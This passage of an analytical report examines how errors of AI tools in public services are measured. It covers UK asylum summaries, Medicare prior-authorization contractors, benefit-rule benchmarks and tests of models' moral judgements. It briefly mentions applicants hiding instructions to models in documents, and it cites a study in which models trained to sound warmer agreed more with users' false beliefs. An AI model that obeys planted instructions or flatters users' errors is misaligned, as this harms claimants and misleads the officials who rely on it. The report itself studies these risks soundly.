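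If caseworkers read everything, they will find page 38 and the omission will probably do little harm. But the 23 minutes saved came out of the time they spent on transcripts. Illingworth argues that the summary saves time only to the extent that it replaces the transcript. This slightly overstates the case, because someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. But the pilot results don't record which pages people read, so they cannot show how much of the saving came from faster reading and how much from skipping.

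The routine quality checks would not settle this either, because they do not cover the summary itself. An assessor who reads the transcript might discover that the caseworker overlooked a threat, but would have no reason to trace the mistake to the summary.

Open Rights Group also disputes that the tools have made the system faster. It calculates that the Home Office made about 42% fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision rose by 29%. Staffing, policy and the mix of cases also affect these figures, so they do not prove that the tools slowed decisions, but they do show that saving minutes on a transcript does not necessarily shorten the wait for a decision.

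### How caseworkers do without the summaries

The error rate for the summaries is hard to interpret without one for human decisions, which the Home Office also has. It routinely samples 2% of asylum decisions and grades them against a written standard. The borders inspector's report, *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), analysed 3,040 of these grades from the year to October 2025, before the summary tool was in general use. It found that 54% of the decisions were satisfactory, 40% had serious flaws although the outcome was probably right, and 6% were probably wrong or had a critical error in an area such as safeguarding.

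This poor record gives defenders of the tools a good argument. Caseworkers typically left the job after about 11 months, and 84% of those who answered the inspector's survey thought that senior managers prioritised quantity over quality. A new caseworker with a 50-page transcript and a demanding target may well miss important facts even when reading it without a language model. Even an imperfect summary might direct them to more of those facts than they would find alone. However, it could not answer questions that the interviewer never asked, and inspectors found that interviewers often failed to explore important facts.

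The 22% and 6% figures are not comparable, because a bad summary leads to a wrong decision only if the caseworker relies on it. A better comparison would use the same 2% sample after April 2026 and record whether each caseworker had used a summary. If the share of decisions that were probably wrong rose from 6% to 9% among caseworkers who used summaries and stayed at 6% among the rest, the tool would be the most likely cause. If the share fell to 4% among those who used summaries, the Home Office would have strong evidence in the tool's favour. The Home Office would first have to clean up its data. Inspectors counted 54% of decisions as satisfactory over 12 months, while the Home Office's own analysis of the same period gave 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two figures.

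### Better results for policy search

The Home Office's search tool did better in its pilot. From October to December 2024, 50 caseworkers in two other offices used it and logged 270 cases, while 30 worked without it and logged 214. Users saved 37 minutes a case on average, about 12 while preparing for the interview and 25 while writing the decision. The two groups had a similar mix of nationalities and reasons for claiming asylum, so easier cases are unlikely to explain the saving.

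Users reported that the tool gave them enough information and references for 82% of their queries. Of the 39 who answered the survey, 79% were confident that it represented the policy notes accurately, and two people (5%) were not. Assessors found no difference in the quality of the sampled decisions, and outcomes were similar across nationalities and types of claim.

The tool's design probably accounts for some of this success. It searches a limited set of documents and provides references. Caseworkers have to open the full policy note before they rely on an answer, so they can check the tool's answers in a way that the summary tool did not allow. Newcomers, who find this research particularly slow, have the most to gain.

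Still, the 82% figure measures satisfaction, not accuracy. A caseworker who asks how a religious minority is treated would probably rate a fluent answer as sufficient even if it left out a recent wave of arrests. In the survey, 54% of respondents said they would keep using the tool, which is surprisingly low given that it saved them 37 minutes a case. Some saw no advantage over searching the notes directly, and three quarters wanted improvements such as more sources.

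Opinions of the tool were more mixed once everyone had it. Tuckett describes its effectiveness and reliability as "varied". By early August 2025, 95 of the 252 caseworkers who answered his survey question on AI had used the tool. Among the 138 who rated the AI tools they had used, 52% agreed that the information was accurate and relevant, 15% disagreed and the rest were neutral. Some may have been rating other products, because 38 caseworkers had used AI tools that were not part of the scheme. Inspectors found that staff had inappropriately used Copilot and ChatGPT in decision letters and interviews. Managers said they had dealt with this misuse, but checks on the approved tools would not have detected it.

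In April 2026 Norris told Parliament that experts were still testing the search tool. By August, Turley had confirmed that the testing had stopped. Nobody has published an error rate for the tool's answers in daily use.

### Medicare's trial of advance approval

In January 2026, Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people and some disabled people, began a trial that could also have produced useful error data. Patients in six states now need approval before more than a dozen procedures, including some spinal injections, and six technology companies handle the requests. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which runs Medicare, hopes to cut waste and fraud. Its *Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model Request for Applications* (2025) cites an estimate that waste makes up a quarter of US health spending.

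It is unclear from published accounts of the trial whether any of the companies use language models. CMS asked for firms with "enhanced technologies" and gave AI, machine learning and "algorithmic decision logic" as examples, which could describe either a language model that reads medical notes or a fixed list of rules. The trial's failures are therefore evidence about automated public decisions in general, but not necessarily about language models.

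A human clinician must review every refusal of treatment, and technology cannot make one alone, according to questions and answers on the website of Warren County, New Jersey. However, the clinician works for the contractor, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the trial "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies for some claims. The published rules do not show how long a clinician spends on each refusal, so readers cannot tell from them whether the review is more than nominal.

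CMS pays the contractors a share of the savings when Medicare does not have to pay a claim. This gives them a reason to refuse requests, which CMS tries to offset by auditing their decisions and cutting the pay of contractors that perform badly. Doctors may also resubmit a refused request as often as they like at the contractor's expense, and a contractor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal. These are reasonable protections, but a contractor still earns money from a wrong refusal if the patient gives up and the audit does not include the case.

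Much of what outsiders know about Medicare's AI prior authorization experiment comes from a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. EFF released about 1,000 pages of records in September and more than 800 in October. Writing for EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*, Cohen (2026) says the records show widespread delays and denials and include reports of harm to patients.

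The letters in the October release show that CMS was monitoring the contractors and found serious problems in the first three months. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* describes warnings to four of the six contractors. Genzeon had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit for an initial decision was three days. Zyter had sent no decision letters at all. CMS told Virtix Health that it had received complaints about blank or incomplete letters, and that the company's denial patterns raised questions about whether it was following the programme's guidance. Genzeon accepted responsibility and said it had fixed most of the causes. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said clinical reviews were unaffected.

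Missing letters and late decisions are easy to count, and CMS could act on them quickly, but they do not show whether the refusals were right. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) reports that the records also showed 5,944 denials. The refusal rate depends on the total number of requests, since 5,944 denials would be about half of 12,000 requests but about 5% of 120,000. Even the true refusal rate would not be an error rate, because the trial is meant to refuse some treatments. A high rate could mean either that the contractors are too strict or that doctors were ordering many useless procedures. CMS requires contractors to report approvals, refusals, resubmissions and reversals, so it should have much of the data needed to find out. *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that Democratic lawmakers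 asked CMS for more of that data in June.

### What it would take to measure errors

The simplest missing figure is the total number of summaries or recommendations the software produces. Software can count these, so an agency could publish the total every month, along with the number that officials used. Medicare's 5,944 refusals could then at least be reported as a refusal rate.

A computer should then pick the cases to check at random, because complaints, inbox reports and appeals, like lawsuits, are not typical of all cases. A random sample also catches mistakes in the applicant's favour, which applicants have little reason to report. In 2025 a Home Office team sampled 47 decisions to grant asylum and found that 37 lacked sufficient evidence, a problem that appeals would not have revealed.

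The person checking needs a standard that does not come from the model. For the asylum summaries, a specialist could read the transcript and list the facts that matter to the claim before opening the summary. A summary should fail if it omits a fact that could change the decision. Two specialists should also grade some of the same summaries independently, since a failure rate is of little use if they often disagree. Ideally, at least one of them would not report to the managers who introduced the tool.

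People who never appeal are the hardest to include in a count of wrong refusals. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 claims, 400 people appeal and 200 of them win. The agency knows of 200 wrong refusals, but the true number could be anywhere from 200 to 800, because nobody has rechecked the other 600 files. Some of those people had hopeless cases, but others were ill or believed the refusal letter. Rechecking a random 100 of the 600 files would give a reasonable estimate of how many refusals were wrong.

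The Home Office has not been able to learn even from the people who do appeal. Since it moved to a new casework system, it has been unable to send data on appeal outcomes back to the offices that made the decisions. (It expected to fix this by the end of 2025.)

Medicare can also check its decisions against what happens to patients afterwards. CMS cites an evaluation of an earlier approval scheme for regular, non-emergency ambulance journeys. The evaluators looked for increases in emergency care, hospital admissions and deaths, and found no adverse effect, even though the scheme had refused some patients. This kind of check does not depend on anyone appealing. No similar records exist for people the UK wrongly sends back to another country, so someone has to reread the file to check an asylum decision.

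## Tests of models on administrative facts and rules

Rereading decided files is slow, and by the time somebody finds a wrong refusal, the claimant has gone without the money. An agency can find many errors earlier by testing the model on cases with known answers. Researchers publish tests like this as benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a scoring method, so that anyone can compare models.

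### Building a test

Test cases should come from the work the model will do. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) uses contested decisions from CalFresh, California's food benefit. Each record contains the agency's reasons, the claimant's objection and the outcome, so the set includes disputes that someone inventing cases might not think of. But contested cases are probably harder than average, so a score on them would understate how well a model handles the whole caseload. An agency could draw most test cases at random and score a set of difficult ones separately.

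Experts should decide the correct answers to a test before anyone runs the model on it. It also helps to have equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers, so that a model that says yes to everyone would score only 50%. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025), which tests whether the way a user talks affects a model's answers, has two questions about each benefit, one where the person qualifies and one where they don't.

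The agency should run each case several times, reword the instructions, and give the model the same documents and software it will have in daily use. Petra's claim would be a poor test if the model received a paragraph of facts, because the hard part was finding page 31. The agency should also keep some questions secret, since developers may have trained the model on public ones. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues hold back 270 questions for this reason in *SNAP scenarios*.

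Suppose an agency tests a model on 160 eligible claims and 40 ineligible ones. The model refuses 8 of the eligible claims and approves 10 of the ineligible ones.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 182 of 200, or 91% |
| False refusal rate | Share of eligible claims that the model refuses | 8 of 160, or 5% |
| False approval rate | Share of ineligible claims that the model approves | 10 of 40, or 25% |
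| Faithfulness | Share of statements in the output that the source supports | 18 of 20 statements in a summary, or 0.90 |
| Calibration | How closely the model's confidence matches its success | 40 of 50 answers given with 90% confidence are right, so the model is overconfident by 10 points |
| Run-to-run consistency | Share of cases with the same result on every run | 184 of 200 claims over five runs, or 92% |

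A model can score well on one measure and fail seriously on another. The summary of Petra's file that left out the discharge letter would have a faithfulness of 1.00, and a model that refused her five times out of five would be perfectly consistent, even if every refusal was wrong.

### Recalling and finding the rules

Medicaid, the US health insurance programme for people with low incomes, has different income limits in each state. In *Right Number, Wrong State?*, Feng (2026) asked two recent models for three of these limits in all 50 states and the District of Columbia, a total of 153 questions. Feng asked each model every question twice. The models had no search tool and did little or no reasoning before answering.

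| | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, limit for pregnant women | 59% | 57% |
| Right answers, limit for infants | 48% | 68% |
| Right answers, limit for parents | 21% | 28% |
| Questions with the same answer both times | 77% | 93% |
| Questions where both answers gave the same figure from another state | 10 of 153 | 25 of 153 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was the more consistent model, but it also repeated more of its errors. For example, it gave New York's income limit when asked about infants in New Mexico. Such an error is hard to spot because the number is a real limit from another state. Many of the wrong answers about parents were the right state's figures from an earlier year. An agency can avoid most of these errors cheaply by having ordinary software look up the limit in a table.

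Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) tests models on questions about SNAP, the main US food benefit, such as how long unspent money stays on a former claimant's card in Missouri. One model answers, a second plays the claimant, and a third grades the conversation against a checklist that SNAP experts have validated, with about seven points per question. In October 2026, Claude Opus 5 led with 77%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 75%. Gemini 4 Argon scored 70%.

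These scores measure the share of checklist points a model meets, which can differ from the share of its answers that are fully correct. When the best model met 71.7% of the points in June, Vals AI concluded that claimants still got incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time, but the score doesn't show that. If a model meets 77% of the points and its misses are independent, only about 16% of its answers meet all seven points (0.77⁷). If the misses all fall on the same few answers, the share could be as high as 77%.

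A missed point also isn't always harmful. In the Missouri example, the model could not find which of two federal expiry rules the state used, so its answer left that open and advised the claimant to plan for the stricter one. The answer missed the checklist point, which required Missouri's rule, but a claimant who followed the advice would have lost nothing. The grading model was also somewhat stricter than the experts. In a trial, its grades differed from theirs on about a fifth of the points, and the experts would have passed roughly two thirds of those.

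Letting the models ask follow-up questions helped much more than letting them search the web. Across the models in the original study, the average score was 28% with neither, 33% with search, 53% with follow-up questions and 58% with both. In an earlier version of the test, follow-up questions added only about 7 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the test's design. It is still plausible that they help, because a model that could ask Petra where she was in April would have a good chance of learning about the hospital.

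The models struggled most with unpublished procedures that vary between local offices. A better model can't recall or find these, but an agency can supply them. The agency should then check that the documents support the model's answers. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026), which tests tools that search statutes, gives an example about whether a state may recover overpaid SNAP benefits from someone's unemployment benefit. One answer was yes, and it cited several provisions, including one on child support. The provisions existed but none authorised the deduction, so a reviewer who checked only that they existed would have missed the problem.

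Tests that give no credit for abstaining favour models that guess, while tests that leave abstentions out of the score favour cautious models. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which covers British government information, counts abstentions separately and scores only the remaining answers for quality. Under such a rule, a model that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets 45 right scores 90% for accuracy, while a model that answers all 100 and gets 80 right scores 80%. The first model is safer because it gives 5 wrong answers instead of 20, but it leaves half the questions unanswered.

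There is good evidence that models have improved on individual questions. Guarino, in *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, gave about 45 models a question about SNAP's limits on a household's assets, and newer models did much better than older ones. One question can't show how far the improvement extends, but the result makes old scores a poor guide to current models.

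### Rules with exceptions to exceptions

Some rules have exceptions to their exceptions. For example, a rule might require people to claim within 28 days unless they had good reason for the delay, but still hold them to the deadline if a relative could have claimed for them. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules of this kind, some from British immigration law and some invented. Their company, Aethis, makes rule-checking software that competes with using a language model alone, so they have an interest in the result.

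In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 61 of 68 cases about an invented spacecraft law. All seven errors were false refusals. The researchers ran each of those cases ten more times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so asking it again or taking a majority vote would not have helped those applicants.

The researchers then tried a prompt that told the model to consider each exemption independently. False refusals fell from seven to four, but the model also made 20 false approvals, and accuracy fell from 90% to 65%. Which prompt is better depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If a false refusal is w times as bad as a false approval, the old prompt's errors have a total weight of 7w and the new prompt's have 4w + 20, so the new prompt is better if w is above about 6.7. An agency handing out emergency food might accept that weighting, but one certifying spacecraft would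 not. Testing cannot determine w, and an agency that picks the most accurate model implicitly sets it to 1, treating both kinds of error as equally bad.

### Reading official documents

Germany expects more than a million of its roughly 5.4 million public employees to retire by 2030, and agencies hope that language models can take over some of their reading. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested 39 models for this work. The researchers work at Bundesdruckerei, a company owned by the German state. They found that agencies often chose models because of media coverage or the developer's nationality.

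The models summarised documents, answered questions about a text and extracted topics, all in German. The material included EU laws, Swiss court decisions and ministry publications. The researchers also rated the models' energy use and political values, and the developers' documentation.

The test for confabulation used GPT-4o Mini to split each answer into separate claims and check whether the text supported each one. The faithfulness score is the share of claims that the text supported. It ranged from 0.20 for a very small model to 0.83, and the large models all scored between 0.77 and 0.83. Averaged over all 39 models, faithfulness was 0.76 on two sets of questions with short passages, but 0.54 on questions about the full text of a law.

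The 46% figure is an unreliable estimate of how many claims about laws the models made up, because GPT-4o Mini often rejected paraphrases and reasonable inferences, and even some answers that matched the reference exactly. When three models judged the same 200 answers, their agreement on faithfulness was 0.51, on a scale where 1 is perfect and researchers usually want at least 0.67. Human judges often agree no better on such tasks. The drop on long legal texts is still a reason for concern, since agencies work with many of them.

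The faithfulness score covers only the question-answering task. For summaries, the researchers compared claims with those in a reference summary and deducted marks for both omitted and added claims. This is closer to what Petra's agency would need. On EU laws, a subset of 15 models averaged 0.52 with the standard prompt. That figure also calls for caution, because two good summaries of a long law can select different points, and the judges agreed only slightly better here than on faithfulness.

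No model was best at everything. Mistral Small 3.1 came first on two sets of summaries but 27th on Swiss court decisions. GPT-4o, which the Home Office's asylum tools use, came seventh for summaries and sixth for answering questions, but 16 models were statistically tied for first place on questions. Rewording the prompt for EU laws moved some of the 15 models by up to seven places, though it changed the scores much less than switching from a weak model to a strong one. An agency can therefore use MÖVE to rule out weak models, and should then test the rest on its own documents.

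The benchmark mainly tests models that an agency can run on its own computers. Most of the 39 models date from 2024 or 2025, and it does not cover the strongest models of late 2026. It has no human comparison, so it cannot show whether an official would summarise a 20,000-word report better than the models do.

### Following a family through its case notes

A child welfare agency in a large Canadian city worried that it was staying involved with some families for too long. Moon, Tamura and colleagues tested whether a language model could track families' progress in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026). Each family has a plan with activities, such as learning to control anger, and caseworkers write notes on every visit and call. The model had to classify whether a note showed work on one of the activities.

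The researchers used Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, a small model from 2024 that they could run locally to keep the notes private. For 100 of the agency's cases, they compared the model's labels with those of a researcher who read all 6,031 notes and consulted two colleagues from the agency about unclear ones.

| Length of case | Agreement with the researcher | Cohen's kappa | Irrelevant notes labelled relevant | Relevant notes missed |
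|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–145 days | 80% | 0.60 | 27% | 14% |
| 146–232 days | 78% | 0.55 | 32% | 14% |
| 233–387 days | 73% | 0.40 | 47% | 15% |
| 388–840 days | 73% | 0.47 | 38% | 13% |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance. It is (a − c)/(1 − c), where a is the actual agreement and c is the agreement expected by chance. In the third group, chance alone would produce about 54% agreement, so 73% agreement gives a kappa of only about 0.4.

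Most of the errors made cases look more on track than they were. In long cases, new problems often made the plan outdated. For example, a parent placed under house arrest might no longer be able to work on visits with the child. The model still tended to connect the notes with the activities in the old plan, so it could miss the point at which a plan needed replacing, when a caseworker would most want a warning.

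Some of the failures probably have simple fixes. The model did not recognise a hospital's acronym or the name of a psychiatric form, and a glossary might help. It could not always tell which parent a note was about because the researchers had removed people's names. The prompt also told the model to summarise each note first and then judge the summary, which could omit the relevant detail, as happened with Petra's file.

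Other disagreements had no obvious right answer. One plan said that the agency would get separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents kept fighting, and the caseworker reluctantly mediated between them herself. A manager might not count this as progress on the plan, because mediation was not the caseworker's job, but caseworkers often do such things to build trust with a family. The researchers settled these cases by discussion, so the "error" rate partly measures how often the model disagreed with a small group of people.

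Newer models can also fail on child welfare tasks, though for a different reason. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) had five models each build a risk prediction tool 30 times. Such a tool may predict something easy to count, like reports to the agency, when the agency needs to know about harm to children. Without added context in the prompt, Claude Opus 5.5 chose the right target 24 times, Claude Fable 5.1 seven times, and GPT-6 Sol three times. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra never did, although GPT-6 Astra acknowledged the issue in 28 of its 30 runs. With the context, all five models succeeded every time. An agency that supplies this context can probably avoid the error, but one that doesn't know to do so may receive a working tool that predicts the wrong thing.

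### Microsoft's diagnostic system

The strongest result for automation comes from medicine. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI "doctors" propose diagnoses, debate them and decide what to ask or test next. The system starts with limited information about a simulated patient and must request the rest. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that it diagnosed 83% of very hard published cases correctly, against 36% for generalist physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases it scored 80%, against 47%.

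Physicians without references scored only 22% on the hard cases, according to 박 (2026), in *"의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*. An earlier version of the study tested physicians only under that kind of restriction, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*, and the new comparison is fairer. It still differs from hospital practice, where specialists or whole teams usually handle such difficult cases. The simulation also did not establish what would happen to patients, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft has arranged to study the system at a Boston hospital.

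Even so, a lead of 33 points on ordinary emergency cases is strong evidence that professional judgement is not always safer than a machine's. The system's way of gathering evidence could also work in public administration. A model that asks for a payslip or a hospital letter when it needs one is much better placed to decide than a model that must rely on a summary. An agency should compare a model with the officers it actually has, who may spend only six minutes on each claim.

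The result applies best to questions with a correct answer, such as what Petra earned, and less well to judgments, such as whether she had good reason for her delay. The simulated patients also gave information on request, but a real claimant may be too ill to reply. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) notes that results depended heavily on the underlying model, so an agency could not assume that a cheaper system of similar design would perform as well.

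### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

This difference is part of a broader claim by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an agency could safely automate much of the calculation in a benefit claim well before it could safely automate the decisions that require discretion.

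Some of the evidence suggests that models do better when answers can be verified than when they need interpretation. MAI-DxO did very well at diagnosis, which can be verified. The spacecraft cases had definite answers, and Claude Opus 4.6's error rate on them fell from 10% to 1.5% within about a month. The child welfare notes needed interpretation, and the model tested on them did worse on the longer and more complicated cases.

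Medicaid income limits are easy to verify, but two recent models got fewer than a third of the limits for parents right because they had no access to the current figures. A phone call to the local office would also settle many of the hardest SNAP questions. The child welfare comparison is weak evidence of a large gap, because it used a small model from 2024 and some of the model's errors came from acronyms. Nobody has published results for a leading 2026 model on the same notes.

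The two kinds of task are also difficult to compare fairly. If two experienced officers agree on only 80% of "good reason" cases, a model that agrees with one of them 78% of the time is doing about as well as a colleague would, but 78% accuracy on calculations would be very poor. A better test would give current models the same files, have several officers decide each discretionary case independently, and compare how often the model agrees with the officers to how often they agree with each other. Until someone runs such a test, the claim is a reasonable working assumption for public administration, with the qualification that the model also needs the relevant facts.

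### Cases that a benchmark leaves out

Test designers have to decide what is true before they can score an answer, but in a real claim the facts may be the main dispute. Suppose Petra said she lost her job when the restaurant closed in March, but her employer had written that she resigned in February. An officer could call her former colleagues or judge how each side answers questions. Most benchmarks treat one version as correct, so a model gets no credit for recognizing that it should not decide yet.

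Test files also tend to be complete. The prompt in *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, for example, contains everything needed to judge eligibility, but Petra might have forgotten to send the discharge letter at all. An agency could test how the model handles missing documents by removing a crucial one from some of its files and counting how often the model asks for it. This would only cover the gaps the agency thought of.

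Applicants will change their behaviour once they learn how a model decides. Some will describe their circumstances more clearly, which is a benefit. Others will copy phrases that seem to win approval, or hide instructions to the model in a document. A false approval rate measured on last year's claims is a poor predictor of how often the model will wrongly approve claims written to get past it. Dalerci and colleagues plan to add tests for hidden instructions, but people who stand to gain money will keep trying methods the tests don't cover.

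A model may change after an agency approves it. Simpson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4's score on insurance cases rose from 96.6% to 100% between March and April 2026, with the same prompt and model name. Nobody had announced the change, and a later one could lower the score. Official upgrades can also make a model worse at a particular job. On the SNAP benchmark, GPT-6 Sol scored 57%, ten points below GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored six points below Claude Opus 5.

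An agency can ask its supplier for a fixed version of the model and repeat the test before accepting a new one, but the test has to be large enough to detect a change in the error rate. If an update raised false refusals from 5% to 8%, a test with 160 eligible claims would show about 13 false refusals instead of 8, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To detect the change reliably, the agency would need roughly 1,000 eligible claims for each version, or fewer if it ran both versions on the same claims. Among a million eligible claims, the same change would mean about 30,000 more false refusals.

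## Tests of models' value judgements

Counting false refusals requires knowing which refusals are false, but many public decisions involve questions that no record can settle, such as whether a hospital stay is a good reason for a 60-day delay. Officials also decide whether repaying a debt would cause hardship, whether a penalty is proportionate to the offence, and which of two homeless families gets the only free flat. Legislatures often leave terms like "hardship" and "proportionate" vague because they can't foresee every case, so officials interpret them using their own values. If a language model recommends the outcome, the recommendation depends instead on the model's values, meaning only its tendency to favour some answers over others.

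A value judgement is ethically grounded only if it stays the same when irrelevant details change, the reasons given for it determined it, and someone is accountable for it. Experiments can test the first condition fairly well. They can also show that a stated reason did not determine the answer, but proving that one did is much harder. Experiments on a model cannot settle whether anyone is accountable, because that is a question of law and argument.

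Even a test of whether a model's moral judgements are stable requires a moral assumption, because someone has to decide which details should not affect them. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) lists several details that change people's judgements, such as how emotionally vivid a case is and how closely the people in it are related. Some of these effects probably reflect prejudice, but others may be reasonable.

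### Where a model's values come from

Language models learn much of how they interpret and judge ideas from training text that is mostly in English. Zaghouani (2026) argues in *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* that models therefore interpret other countries' political ideas in terms of a narrow range of institutions. Wolof speakers in Senegal, for example, use *demokaraasi* to mean collective security and solidarity more than a choice between candidates. A model summarising a public consultation there could quote people accurately but sort their comments under the wrong idea of democracy. Zaghouani supports the argument with examples and does not measure how often models make such errors.

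Developers then adjust the model using people's ratings of its answers, and training for one quality can change others. The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026) describes a study in *Nature* in which researchers retrained five models to sound warmer. The warmer versions made more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. An agency that asks its supplier for a kinder tone in refusal letters may therefore also get a model that judges cases differently.

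Researchers have also trained models on moral judgements collected from the public. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* examines the argument for this, which draws on the Condorcet jury theorem. If 101 people judge independently and each is right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 2% of the time, so the method suits easy cases much better than hard ones. It can go wrong even on easy cases. Delphi, an early model trained this way, classed torturing a cat in secret as "cruel" but torturing one "if others don't see it" as "okay".

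Some developers also write down principles and train the model to follow them. *Governing AI through character*, a study of Anthropic's public texts, uses the term "moral compression" for turning many conflicting moral views into a portable principle, a score or an ordered list. Training needs something this simple, but the company then decides which disagreements to keep when it chooses principles, prompts and thresholds, before any agency sees the model.

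One company's choices can therefore affect benefit offices in dozens of countries. An agency can override them on questions it foresees, for instance by instructing the model to accept any hospital stay as a good reason. The developer's defaults apply to everything else, and an update could change them in every country on the same day. No legislature voted for these defaults, and the values laundering that Caputo warns of could happen without the agency's knowledge. However, published principles are at least open to criticism, whereas few officials have ever written down what they count as hardship.

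### Rewording and reordering moral questions

The largest recent test of stability, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong in everyday quarrels. One model rewrote each post in 11 ways that kept the core conflict, and four others then judged who was at fault. In separate runs, the researchers left the posts unchanged and varied only how they asked for a verdict.

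| Change | GPT-4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3 | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (three runs that did not all agree) | 4% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| A trivial detail added, removed or altered | 7% | 7% | 8% | 8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 17% | 23% | 27% | 30% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 21% | 13% | 27% | 30% |
| Same instructions moved to a separate system message | 39% | 11% | 19% | 21% |
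| No instructions, only the story | 47% | 53% | 51% | 69% |

Trivial details changed the models' judgements little beyond their ordinary variation between runs. Some of the changes caused by point of view could be reasonable, since a sensible judge might discount a story that the accused tells about himself. But they matter for Petra, because a model may treat "I was in hospital" in her own letter differently from "the claimant states that she was in hospital" in an officer's note.

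Moving the instructions adds no information about the quarrel, so it does not justify a different verdict. The last row probably overstates the problem, because without instructions the models often gave advice and blamed nobody, and another model had to convert that advice into a verdict. Longer reasoning did not remove the instability, as four reasoning models still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. All of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

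In *Do large language models rank moral values?* (November 2026), Wasson, Song and colleagues tested whether a model's choices could come from any ranking of moral wrongs. A ranking must be transitive, so a model that judges A worse than B and B worse than C must also judge A worse than C. The test covered five models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.2. Each model compared seven kinds of wrong, including disloyalty and physical harm, two at a time. The researchers used six sets of examples and presented every pair in both orders, which produced 60 sets of choices across the five models.

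In 36 of the 60, a single ranking fitted the model's majority choice on every pair. Only 8 passed when the model had to favour the higher-ranked wrong at least 90% of the time. Reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way transitivity failed, in 26 of 30 comparisons. GPT-5.2 was the most consistent, with the same result in three of its six comparisons. In one of Grok's sets, physical harm fell from the worst wrong to the second least bad.

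When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, most of this disorder disappeared, and four of the five models appeared to share nearly the same sensible ranking. Suppose a model judges A worse than B 90% of the time when A is listed first and 20% of the time when it is listed second. The average is 55%, which looks like a mild preference for A, even though changing the order shifted the result by 70 percentage points. A supplier's average score on a moral benchmark could hide the same order effect. However, the researchers ran the models without reasoning and read their preferences from the first word of the answer, so an agency that lets a model reason first may see different results.

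*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) warns that a model may pass tests with new formats and paraphrases while its moral stance still depends on whether a proposal contains a negation. If a committee sees only the model's recommendation, the analyst who worded the question may have unintentionally decided the outcome.

### Who gets housing first

Caseworkers in St. Louis decide which homeless households get a place in a shelter and which get scarce transitional housing with long-term support. Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, gave language models real assessments from 2021 to 2024 and had them choose between two households at a time, then combined the choices into a full ranking. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official vulnerability scores. They also predicted caseworkers' decisions less well than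 the official scores did, although those scores weren't good predictors either.

The wording of the prompt may partly explain this, because it mentioned household need and available resources but did not give a rule for weighing them. Homelessness services in the United States usually put the most vulnerable first, while medical triage often favours whoever would benefit most. Both principles are defensible, and they can produce opposite rankings. A community has to choose one, and if the model's instructions do not include that choice, the model will apply its own mixture.

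In *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026), Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues set out two measures that an agency could use before trusting such a ranking. The coefficient of consistency, ζ, counts circular triads, in which A comes before B, B before C, and C before A:

ζ = 1 − T/T_max

T is the number of circular triads and T_max is the largest number possible, which is n(n² − 1)/24 for an odd number n of households. Suppose there are five households. One beats all the others, another beats the remaining three, and those three beat each other in a circle. T is then 1, T_max is 5, and ζ is 0.8. The order of the last three households depends on how the software happens to break the circle, so one of them could arbitrarily miss out on housing.

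Kendall's τ compares two runs. It is the number of pairs that both runs put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If two runs disagree on 2 of the 10 pairs, τ is (8 − 2)/10, or 0.6. A high ζ does not guarantee a high τ. A lottery that shuffles the list before each run has a ζ of 1 every time, because each list is a proper ranking, but its τ averages zero. On data from homelessness services and emergency departments, Llama always scored best on ζ and Qwen on τ, so an agency that checked only one measure would pick a different model depending on which one it used.

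### Cases that differ only in a personal trait

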